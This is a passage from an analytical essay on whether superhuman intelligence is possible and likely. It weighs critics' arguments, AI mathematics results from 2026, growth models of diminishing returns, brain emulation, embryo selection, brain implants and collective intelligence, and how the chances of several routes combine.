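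Landgrebe and Smith argue that even a very powerful computer could not simulate the physics of a brain unless somebody first supplied the equations and starting state for some 10^26 interacting particles, along with the environment they exchange energy with. This is hard to dispute as an objection to simulating a brain particle by particle. But Chalmers asked only for a simulation that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, and a machine that learns does not start from a model of a brain, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without modelling the champion's neurons.

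Landgrebe and Smith's argument from training data also has a gap. When the future differs from the past, a learning system is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it may still do so. Humans have no such guarantee and manage anyway. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, since they call the ability to respond well to a non-ergodic world without preparation intelligence. They need to explain why a physical brain can have this ability and a physical machine cannot. Saying that "computers only run models" explains this only if every adaptive response requires a complete model of what it responds to. Even if they are right, their argument rules out only the routes that depend on computers, and humans might still be genetically enhanced.

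Landgrebe and Smith assume that general intelligence exists when they say machines lack it. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, doubts that it does. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is many separate abilities with no common scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that future machines will be clever in different ways from us, which may be very useful, but not more intelligent overall. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each task less well than a specialist.

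A machine that outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work is superhuman, even if its abilities can't be combined into a single score. Similarly, a decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete, however the events are weighted. Chalmers showed that his argument doesn't require a single measure of intelligence either. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability, and another ability we care about that increases with it. Whether scientific talent would increase with programming skill is an open question, and it is more doubtful that wisdom would.

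Kelly's point about trade-offs is better, but it compares a general machine with specialised ones, when the general machine only has to beat the best humans to be superhuman. Humans face trade-offs too, and have much less energy and space to work with. The general machine can also always use a specialised one.

### What AI could do at the end of 2026

In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school pupils in the world. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63 per cent are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. Each result took the equivalent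 of three hours of ordinary use, and Leech et al. very loosely estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI help, and finds no precedent in the history of science. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 per cent, so the progress did not come mainly from machines searching for counterexamples.

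djbinder's word "superhuman" seems right for these problems, and the results weaken several of the arguments above. Landgrebe and Smith rely heavily on the point that benchmarks had leaked into training data, and on coding they have a case. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing in a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also recite some of the official solutions from memory. On a successor test that used code the models had not seen, leading systems scored about 23 per cent, against more than 70 per cent for comparable models on the old test, although the new tasks were also harder. Leaks cannot explain the proofs, because there were no known answers to leak.

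Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines would not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. A proof of an open conjecture is such a sequence, and their paper is dated three days after OpenAI published hundreds of results of that kind. They could reply that the models only recombine what mathematicians already knew. A reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives that reply some support, but also suggests that such recombination can be creative. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He remarked that mathematicians are commonly said to get by on a few tricks each, and then called the solutions deeply creative.

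The results also bear on older objections. J. R. Lucas and Penrose both used Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove, to argue that human minds outstrip any machine. Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes their logic, which concerns what machines could do in principle. But anyone who took it to mean that machines would lag behind in mathematical insight was wrong. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) had already separated the two issues. Finding proofs is provably hard as a general problem with infinitely many cases, but the cases mathematicians care about might be much easier than the worst ones. Guerzhoy found the same gap between learning an arbitrary distribution and learning ours.

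Kelly asked why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, but they are not at the maximum in solving mathematical problems, at least.

However, mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its rules are fixed, a computer can check many of the answers, and the problem doesn't change while the solver works on it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that the ideas behind them would lead to some. Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is about open-ended environments, which are more like office work than mathematical proof.

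Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on something close to that, using tasks from its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It marked the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent. These tasks require models to gather context for themselves, whereas ordinary benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described a round with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of benchmarks.

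A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still fall short at actual work. Scores on the index also vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored a record 170 on the mathematics version but 164 on the software version, behind a rival's 167. These results would not surprise Kelly. In late 2026 the best AI systems were well below superhuman intelligence. They outdid every human at one of the hardest intellectual activities there is, but fell short of a competent employee at the everyday work of a research group.

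It is much less clear whether the remaining gap is permanent or temporary, because two rounds a month apart are too few to show a trend. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, scores on open-ended work should stall while scores on closed problems keep rising. If AI is only slower to learn tasks that are hard to grade, both should rise. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, expects both to rise. When he tried to automate his job in an earlier experiment, AI failed every task, but he forecast that it would be able to do at least one of them by the end of the decade.

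The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts such forecasts. In September he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He may be right about the last point, which the proofs do not settle. But not knowing how to build something now is poor evidence that nobody ever will. Newport also points out that much of the most impressive AI has little to do with language models. AI could therefore still lead to superintelligence even if language models stall.

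### Could progress level off?

An argument for possibility can succeed and progress can still stop short of its goal. Theodore Modis, the critic of Kurzweil's data, has argued that rapid growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. In the standard version, called logistic growth, a quantity A grows at the rate

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is a ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to nothing and growth stops.

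World population is the standard warning against assuming that a growth trend will continue. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that fitted the trend closely predicted that population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

S-curves are a good reason not to extend an exponential trend for ever, but they give little indication of where the ceiling is. If AI capability is 1 today, its growth rate is 99 per cent of the initial rate with a ceiling of 100, and 99.99 per cent with a ceiling of 10,000. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart. A ceiling somewhere above the human level would prevent an endless explosion but still leave plenty of room for superhuman intelligence. A ceiling just below the human level would be quite a coincidence. Chalmers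 similarly argued that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the highest intelligence that physics allows.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, avoids that problem by disputing how fast machine intelligence would grow. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they will then improve at an accelerating pace until they are thousands of times more intelligent than we are. He says this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

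His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first and the rest are harder to catch. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect in several industries. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies sustained the trend only by adding more people and money. Other researchers found a similar decline in medicine, where a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

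Thorstad adds that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of the work of improving an AI without limit, but could not speed up the rest, the whole would go only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, however clever the designer is. Physics also sets limits, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

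He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

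This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that a measure of intelligence on which his argument works can nearly always be rescaled into one on which it fails. The choice of scale matters very little to whether superhuman intelligence arrives, because that depends on whether machines surpass the best humans, as they have at chess on every scale.

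Thorstad's strongest argument is against the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it with one example, in which the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of a field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example is evidence about design ability rather than intelligence.

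Yudkowsky (2013) gives a better reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer for the later steps. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and evolution works differently from research, but it is evidence from the relevant range of intelligence. He also points out that human scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains. An AI could improve itself in a similar way, so the record of human research may understate what it would achieve.

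The solved problems of 2026 also seem to count against Thorstad, since AI went from the level of a gifted school pupil to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months. He could fairly answer that this is another local observation, because we can't tell from a burst of progress how long it will last.

### What diminishing returns do to the date

Even if Thorstad is right about everything, it does not follow that superhuman intelligence will never arrive. An equation from the economics of growth, which Charles Jones made standard, shows why:

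dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the ability of the best systems, L is the amount of research effort, and the constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If L is constant, the terms in front of A^φ combine into a single constant c, and the equation becomes the simple model that Sandberg reviewed, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is above 1.

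Ideas that get harder to find correspond to φ below 1. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is then c·A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises. But the equation can be solved exactly, and the answer is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·c·t]^(1/(1−φ))

where A₀ is the ability at the start. The part in square brackets goes up by the same amount every year and the power outside is positive, so A passes every level sooner or later. The table shows how long that takes if ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

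| φ | Years to double | Years to reach 10 times | Years to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 69 | 230 | 461 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 432 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |
| −1 | 150 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Diminishing returns alone therefore do not prevent superhuman intelligence, but they can delay it for a very long time. With φ at −1 and a target of 100 times today's ability, reaching the target would take half a million years of uninterrupted research. The equation also leaves out physical limits. If there is a ceiling below the target, further research will never reach it.

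The history of computer chips gives a rough idea of φ in one industry. Research effort had to grow by nearly 7 per cent a year to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity over 43 years. When effort grows at a steady rate n, ability in this model eventually grows at λn/(1−φ). Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year, so if λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. Had effort stayed at its initial level, progress would have slowed but continued, with a thousandfold improvement taking about 43 years rather than 20.

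Believers in an intelligence explosion object to Thorstad's argument on the grounds that research effort need not come from people. He is right that ideas get harder to find whoever is looking for them. But he also says that his claim concerns the yield from a fixed amount of effort, and machines that can do research would change that amount. If research effort L rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = δ·A^(λ+φ), up to a constant, and growth explodes whenever λ + φ is greater than 1. With the figures for chips, the sum is 1.8. But an explosion requires every input to grow along with A, including factories, electricity and experiments that can't be sped up. Thorstad's bottlenecks apply fully here, and nobody has measured φ for intelligence itself.

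A shrinking L has the opposite effect. Jones studied a world in which the population, and with it the number of researchers, declines exponentially. If effort falls at a rate n each year, A no longer grows without limit. It approaches

A∞ = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·c/(λn)]^(1/(1−φ))

where c is now the value at the start. Take the case from the table in which φ is 0.5, set λ to 1, and let effort fall by 1 per cent a year. Ability then never gets beyond 2.25 times its starting level. If superhuman intelligence requires three times that level, it never comes, although nobody has banned it and research never entirely stops. If effort falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the ceiling rises to 36.

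The ceiling arises because all future research effort adds up to a finite total. There would be no ceiling if the population halved and then held steady, or if effort shrank slowly enough for the total to keep growing without limit. Falling birth rates would matter much less if machines took over the research, since research effort could then rise while the number of human scientists fell.

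## Could superhuman intelligence come from human brains instead?

Research effort could also grow if researchers became more capable. Vinge thought improving people was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building machines. He wrote that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so adding to a working mind should take less effort than understanding one and building it from nothing.

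More than thirty years later, AI has advanced much further than any attempt to improve people. One reason is that brains are much harder to work on than programs, which engineers can copy in seconds, record in full and change and rerun the same day. Nobody can copy a brain or record more than a tiny fraction of its activity, and a change to its genes takes decades to show results. Each route that starts from human brains has to get round these limits.

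### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would get round it by turning the brain into a program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

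The first stage is scanning. To see individual connections, technicians preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map made this way so far, which took a decade. It covers the whole brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain. That fragment has roughly 120,000 neurons, fewer than the fly, but four times as many connections.

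The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the fly map and 700,000 times as many as the mouse fragment. Estimates of its connections start at 100 trillion, 800,000 times the fly's total. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, at present speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain. This would be an enormous industrial project, but the laws of physics allow it, and preserved tissue keeps for as long as the imaging takes.

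The next step is reconstruction, in which software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average. A few years later, a project called FlyWire had cut this to 19 minutes. Human neurons are bigger and more tangled. When researchers released a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, experts were spending more than 3.5 hours on each neuron and had finished 104 out of about 16,000 cells. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 150 million years of full-time work.

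The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another hundredfold fall would bring that down to $86 billion, which a rich country could afford. A fall of that size is quite conceivable, because the newest tracing software makes about 90% fewer errors of some important kinds than earlier versions did.

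The last stage, simulation, requires more than a complete map. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Other microscopes can show some of these molecules if the tissue is first swollen with a gel, but nobody has tried this on anything close to the size of a human brain. Researchers can also study how neurons behave by recording them in a living animal, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each time one fires. In zebrafish larvae, which are transparent, the best recordings cover around 70,000 neurons about once a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. In humans, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes.

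Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a full recording of the human brain will never be possible. An emulation would therefore have to infer what neurons do from how they look and connect, and nobody can do this reliably even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but models built on the map still reproduce only particular behaviours. This suggests that scanning more brains, however cheaply, will not be enough to emulate one.

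Researchers hope to measure brain activity and wiring in the same small animal, learn how one depends on the other, and apply that to larger brains. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for one zebrafish larva. No one knows whether a rule that holds for fish would also hold for people.

Simulations as large as the human brain already exist, but their size is little evidence that they work like one. One by Lu and colleagues has 86 billion simplified neurons and runs on 14,012 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had no map of the connections between individual neurons, so they assigned them statistically, using brain scans that cannot show single neurons. After tuning, the model's activity in the regions that received input had a correlation above 0.98 with scans of a real brain. But very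 different arrangements of neurons can produce much the same overall activity, so even a close match is weak evidence that the wiring is right.

A similar problem arose in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) described a model of the fly's brain that controlled a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". The brain model came from Philip Shiu and colleagues, who had reported in 2024 that it got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. If the company's figure comes from this result, it measures how well the model predicted experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming, before anyone connected it to a simulated body.

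Much of the fly's behavior also came from its body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body's designers had already programmed it to walk and groom, so the brain model only switched these routines on and off. A random number generator connected to such a body could also look like a fly. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it had reason to welcome a success. Andregg himself acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, among other limits. That would be a serious defect in an emulated scientist, who could not build up new knowledge of a problem.

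If emulation worked, its most direct product would be a weakly superhuman mind, a particular person running faster. Lu's model would have to run at least 650 times faster to think at ten times human speed. It would have to run 65 million times faster to match the captive in Vinge's example, who thinks a million times faster than the captors. Andregg notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating brains the size of a mammal's are memory and the links between chips.

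Owners of an emulation could also run many copies of it. A thousand copies of a great mathematician could achieve a lot together, but each would have the original's blind spots. A strongly superhuman mind would need a better design, which researchers could try to find by altering a copy, testing it and restoring the original if the change went badly.

*How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute, reports that scientists now consider emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. That confidence goes beyond the evidence, because nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. If single molecules and their shapes matter, the task is far bigger than any of the estimates above. But fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress so far is only weak evidence that it can't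 be done. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the more pressing question of whether emulations could arrive soon enough to make the first superhuman AIs less dangerous.

### Choosing and changing genes

Biological enhancement doesn't require understanding how a brain works. People differ in intelligence partly because of their genes, so parents could have cleverer children by choosing or changing those genes. The simplest method is embryo selection. A couple uses in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to create several embryos, and a laboratory gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score.

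A short formula gives the expected benefit:

expected gain = m × s × r

Here n is the number of embryos, and m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. The spread s is the standard deviation of genetic potential among siblings, in IQ points. The accuracy r is the correlation between the scores and the siblings' real genetic differences, so a perfect predictor has an r of 1.

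For ten embryos, m is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If half its variance is genetic, and siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, then s is 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) uses these figures. With a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

Real predictors are much less accurate. Geneticists usually report the share v of the variance in test scores that a predictor explains. If half the variance is genetic, the predictor's accuracy is r = √(v/0.5).

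| Predictor | Share of variance explained | Accuracy r | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 1.00 | 11.5 points |
| Ceiling estimated from unrelated people | 33% | 0.81 | 9.4 points |
| Ceiling estimated from siblings | 14% | 0.53 | 6.1 points |
| Best academic scores, tested on unrelated people | 11% | 0.47 | 5.4 points |
| A score from 2022 | 4.9% | 0.31 | 3.6 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimates that selecting among ten embryos based on common variants could add at most 9 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written by a critic, puts the ceiling at 6. They disagree less than they seem to, since both use the same formula and differ in who the geneticists studied. The higher figure relies on studies of unrelated people, where a genetic score also picks up differences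 between families, such as parents whose genes affect the home they provide. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them.

The lower ceiling is therefore the more relevant one, and the same problem affects the 11 per cent in the table. That figure comes from *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities*, which notes that scores for cognitive traits show especially strong family effects. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because many large genetic studies use intelligence tests that last only a few minutes, and noisy tests make any predictor look worse than it is. If a score explained 20 per cent of the variance in underlying ability among siblings, the gain would be about 7 points.

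With current predictors, a couple with ten healthy embryos could expect to gain about 4 to 7 points, and few couples have that many embryos. The critic points out that one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. More embryos would not help much, because m rises so slowly that its value for 1,000 embryos, 3.24, is only about twice its value for ten. Fertility clinics don't offer polygenic screening as standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists warnings from professional societies that it is not ready.

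Small gains could still matter if everybody made them. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. If the spread of scores stayed the same, raising the average by 3.6 points would nearly triple the number of such people, and raising it by 11.5 points would multiply it by about twenty. Society would have many more outstanding researchers, even if none were cleverer than the best alive today.

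Repeated selection could raise intelligence further. Biologists have bred mice from eggs that they grew from stem cells. If the same became possible with human cells, a laboratory could select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to reach adulthood. If every round worked as well as the first, ten rounds would add 115 points at 11.5 points each, or 36 at 3.6 each. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up genetic variation and a score based on ordinary people becomes less reliable as the embryos' genomes become less like any that exist.

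A toy model shows how far repeated selection might go in principle. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each person has an independent 50% chance of getting the favourable version of each one. The average person has 5,000 favourable versions and the standard deviation is 50, so somebody with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. Nobody in history would have come close to that. It converts to more than 1,000 IQ points above the average, but such a score is meaningless because IQ only ranks people against each other. The effects would surely stop adding up long before then, and some of the variants would do harm elsewhere in the body. But the model shows why the best human genome so far is unlikely to be the best possible, and why a strongly superhuman person is at least conceivable.

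Gene editing would change the variants directly. In the toy model, each favourable version is worth about 0.2 IQ points, so it would take 54 successful edits to match the gain from choosing perfectly among ten embryos. Real variants have unequal effects, and an editor would start with the largest. But polygenic scores rely mostly on markers that tend to be inherited along with the variant that matters, and geneticists often don't know which variant that is. Editing the marker instead would do nothing. Testing the child couldn't show whether a single edit had worked, because an effect of 0.2 points is too small to detect in a test whose results vary by 8. Each edit also adds some risk of damage, and many scientists have called for a moratorium on edits that children would inherit.

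All these methods involve an unavoidable delay, because the children have to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to lead a research group before the 2050s. If that generation then designed a more intelligent one, the next results would come around 2080. AI developers, by contrast, often replace their models within a year.

### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces could help today's adults. To implant the devices now in trials, surgeons place electrodes in the cortex. Software then learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements, so a paralysed patient can move a cursor by trying to move a hand.

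Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first three patients in one trial had used it for more than 4,900 hours, recently for about six and a half hours a day independently. They controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. This is a large improvement in daily life for people who cannot use their hands, but it is a very slow way to amplify a healthy mind, since linguists estimate that ordinary speech carries about 39 bits per second.

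In 1993, Vinge estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. At 8 bits per second, sending what that connection could carry in one second would take nearly 35 hours. He also thought that adding a fast new channel to the brain would be vastly harder than using an existing one, because a grid of electrodes is useless unless the brain can make sense of the signals.

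Nobody knows how fast data would have to move between a person and a computer for the two to become a single thinker. For comparison, the brain's two halves work together as one mind through a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, about 200,000 times the number of electrodes on the N1. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled roughly every five years. At that pace, implants would go from a thousand channels to a million in fifty years. Optical methods have recently made recording faster, but most of them require genetic changes to the neurons, which rules them out for human patients.

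Bostrom raised several doubts about brain implants in *Superintelligence*. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. Healthy people would take these risks for benefits they could mostly get from a screen and a keyboard. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has evolved a lot of machinery to interpret them. When someone reads slowly, it is usually because thinking about the text takes time, and sending the text straight into the cortex would not change that. One person also could not simply download another's thoughts, because each brain stores its concepts in its own way.

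The objection about surgery is the weakest of these, because risks tend to fall with practice. In one N1 patient, some threads pulled back from the brain after the operation, but the engineers adjusted the software to maintain performance. Bostrom's point about the retina applies to input, but people can express their thoughts only as fast as they can talk or type, so a fast connection out of the brain would let even healthy people express themselves faster. Each brain has its own private code, but brains are good at learning. Vinge suggested that for a slow link, surgeons might not have to choose their target neurons precisely, since the patient would adapt. For faster links, he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes from the start. If that worked in people, we would again have to wait a human generation for the results.

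None of these answers addresses the slowness of thought itself. A faster connection lets a person consult a computer more easily, but the person still has to understand the reply. The pair could become far more intelligent than any human only if the computer did most of the thinking, which would require a computer that was already close to superhuman. An interface might determine who benefits from such a machine, which was a large part of what Kurzweil wanted from merging with one, but people would still have to build the machine.

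### Groups that outthink their members

Networks and organisations differ from the other routes because they already outperform every individual at many tasks. No single person could design and build an airliner. The fly maps are another example. Checking the software's work on the map of the female fly brain that FlyWire published in 2024 took 33 years of human labour, not counting the work of the microscopists and programmers. A scientific community also knows far more than any of its members and corrects many of their mistakes.

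Vinge observed in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If a person working with a computer counts as a superhuman intelligence, then superhuman intelligence already existed when he wrote. For the same reason, critics say it is trivial to claim that superhuman intelligence is inevitable if the term includes organisations, since nobody learns anything about the future from that claim.

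Bostrom avoided this in *Superintelligence* by raising the standard. He counts a collective as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms any current thinking system, including today's companies and universities, in many very general fields. By that standard the claim is about the future, but it needs evidence that groups can improve that much.

Adding more people is not a promising way to reach superhuman intelligence. If a group gives a problem to all its members and uses the best answer, its result depends on the expected maximum of n draws, as in embryo selection. The best of ten people is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. Groups do better when they can divide the work, but coordination takes up more of their time as they grow, because the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

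Some problems are also hard to divide among people because one person has to hold all the parts in mind at once. Vinge used the example of a dog to show that speeding up a mind does not make it a better kind of mind. Adding more minds seems no more effective, since a thousand dogs would not produce human insight either. Humans can at least write down what they find, so each person can start from what others have found. A mathematician, for example, can rely on a theorem without having checked its proof. But in a group of unaided humans, someone has to be capable of each new step, so even a very large group could not reach an idea that no human could ever grasp.

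Better tools could help a group more than extra members. Vinge wanted software that would keep meetings focused and separate people's expertise from their egos, and he thought the world was vastly underestimating the Internet. He was right about its influence, but as researchers went online, the productivity of chip research kept falling, and so did the number of new drugs per billion dollars spent. Connecting most of the world's scientists was not enough to set off runaway growth, though the decline might have been worse without the Internet.

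Teams of people and AI systems are more promising, and in mathematics they are already solving problems that no one had been able to solve. It is unclear how long the people will remain necessary. Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments to see whether they could beat either partner alone. Players tried it, and for some years the best teams did beat the best programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing and can easily make the play worse.

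## Do several routes make arrival nearly certain?

Every route to superhuman intelligence has serious obstacles, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that any particular one will succeed. But if a single success is enough, the sceptic has to be right about every route. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that having several paths raises the probability that at least one will get there: "If one path turns out to be blocked, we can still progress."

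His readers disagree about how much he meant this to show. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, attributes to him only the view that superhuman intelligence this century is "a serious possibility". It also gives a second reason for that view, that intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. A critical review, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, reads him as arguing that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. Near certainty is a stronger claim than either, and whether the routes support it depends on how their chances of success combine.

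### Adding up the chances

Suppose there are n routes, with probabilities of success p₁, p₂ and so on. If they are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one does not change the chances of the others, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The product on the right is the chance that every route fails. With four routes at 50 per cent each, it is one in sixteen, so the chance of at least one success is 94 per cent. Ten less likely routes, at 20 per cent each, still give 89 per cent. Fifty per cent is not an absurd figure for a single route. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that whole brain emulation had about a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2064.

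Now suppose that all four routes depend on a shared condition that has a 60 per cent chance of holding, and that each route's overall chance of success is still 50 per cent. If the condition fails, all four routes fail. If it holds, each route must have a 50/60, or 83 per cent, chance of success to keep its overall chance at 50 per cent. The chance that all four would then fail is 1 in 1,296. The overall chance that at least one route succeeds is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 1/1,296), or just under 60 per cent.

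| Number of routes, each with a 50% chance | Independent | All need a condition with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 59.95% |
| 10 | 99.9% | just under 60% |

However many routes there are, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed the chance that the shared condition holds. Each route has the same chance of success in both columns, so assessing the routes one at a time would not reveal the difference.

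The 50 per cent could also be each route's chance if the condition holds. Each route's overall chance would then fall to 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 56 per cent.

### Backups that fail together

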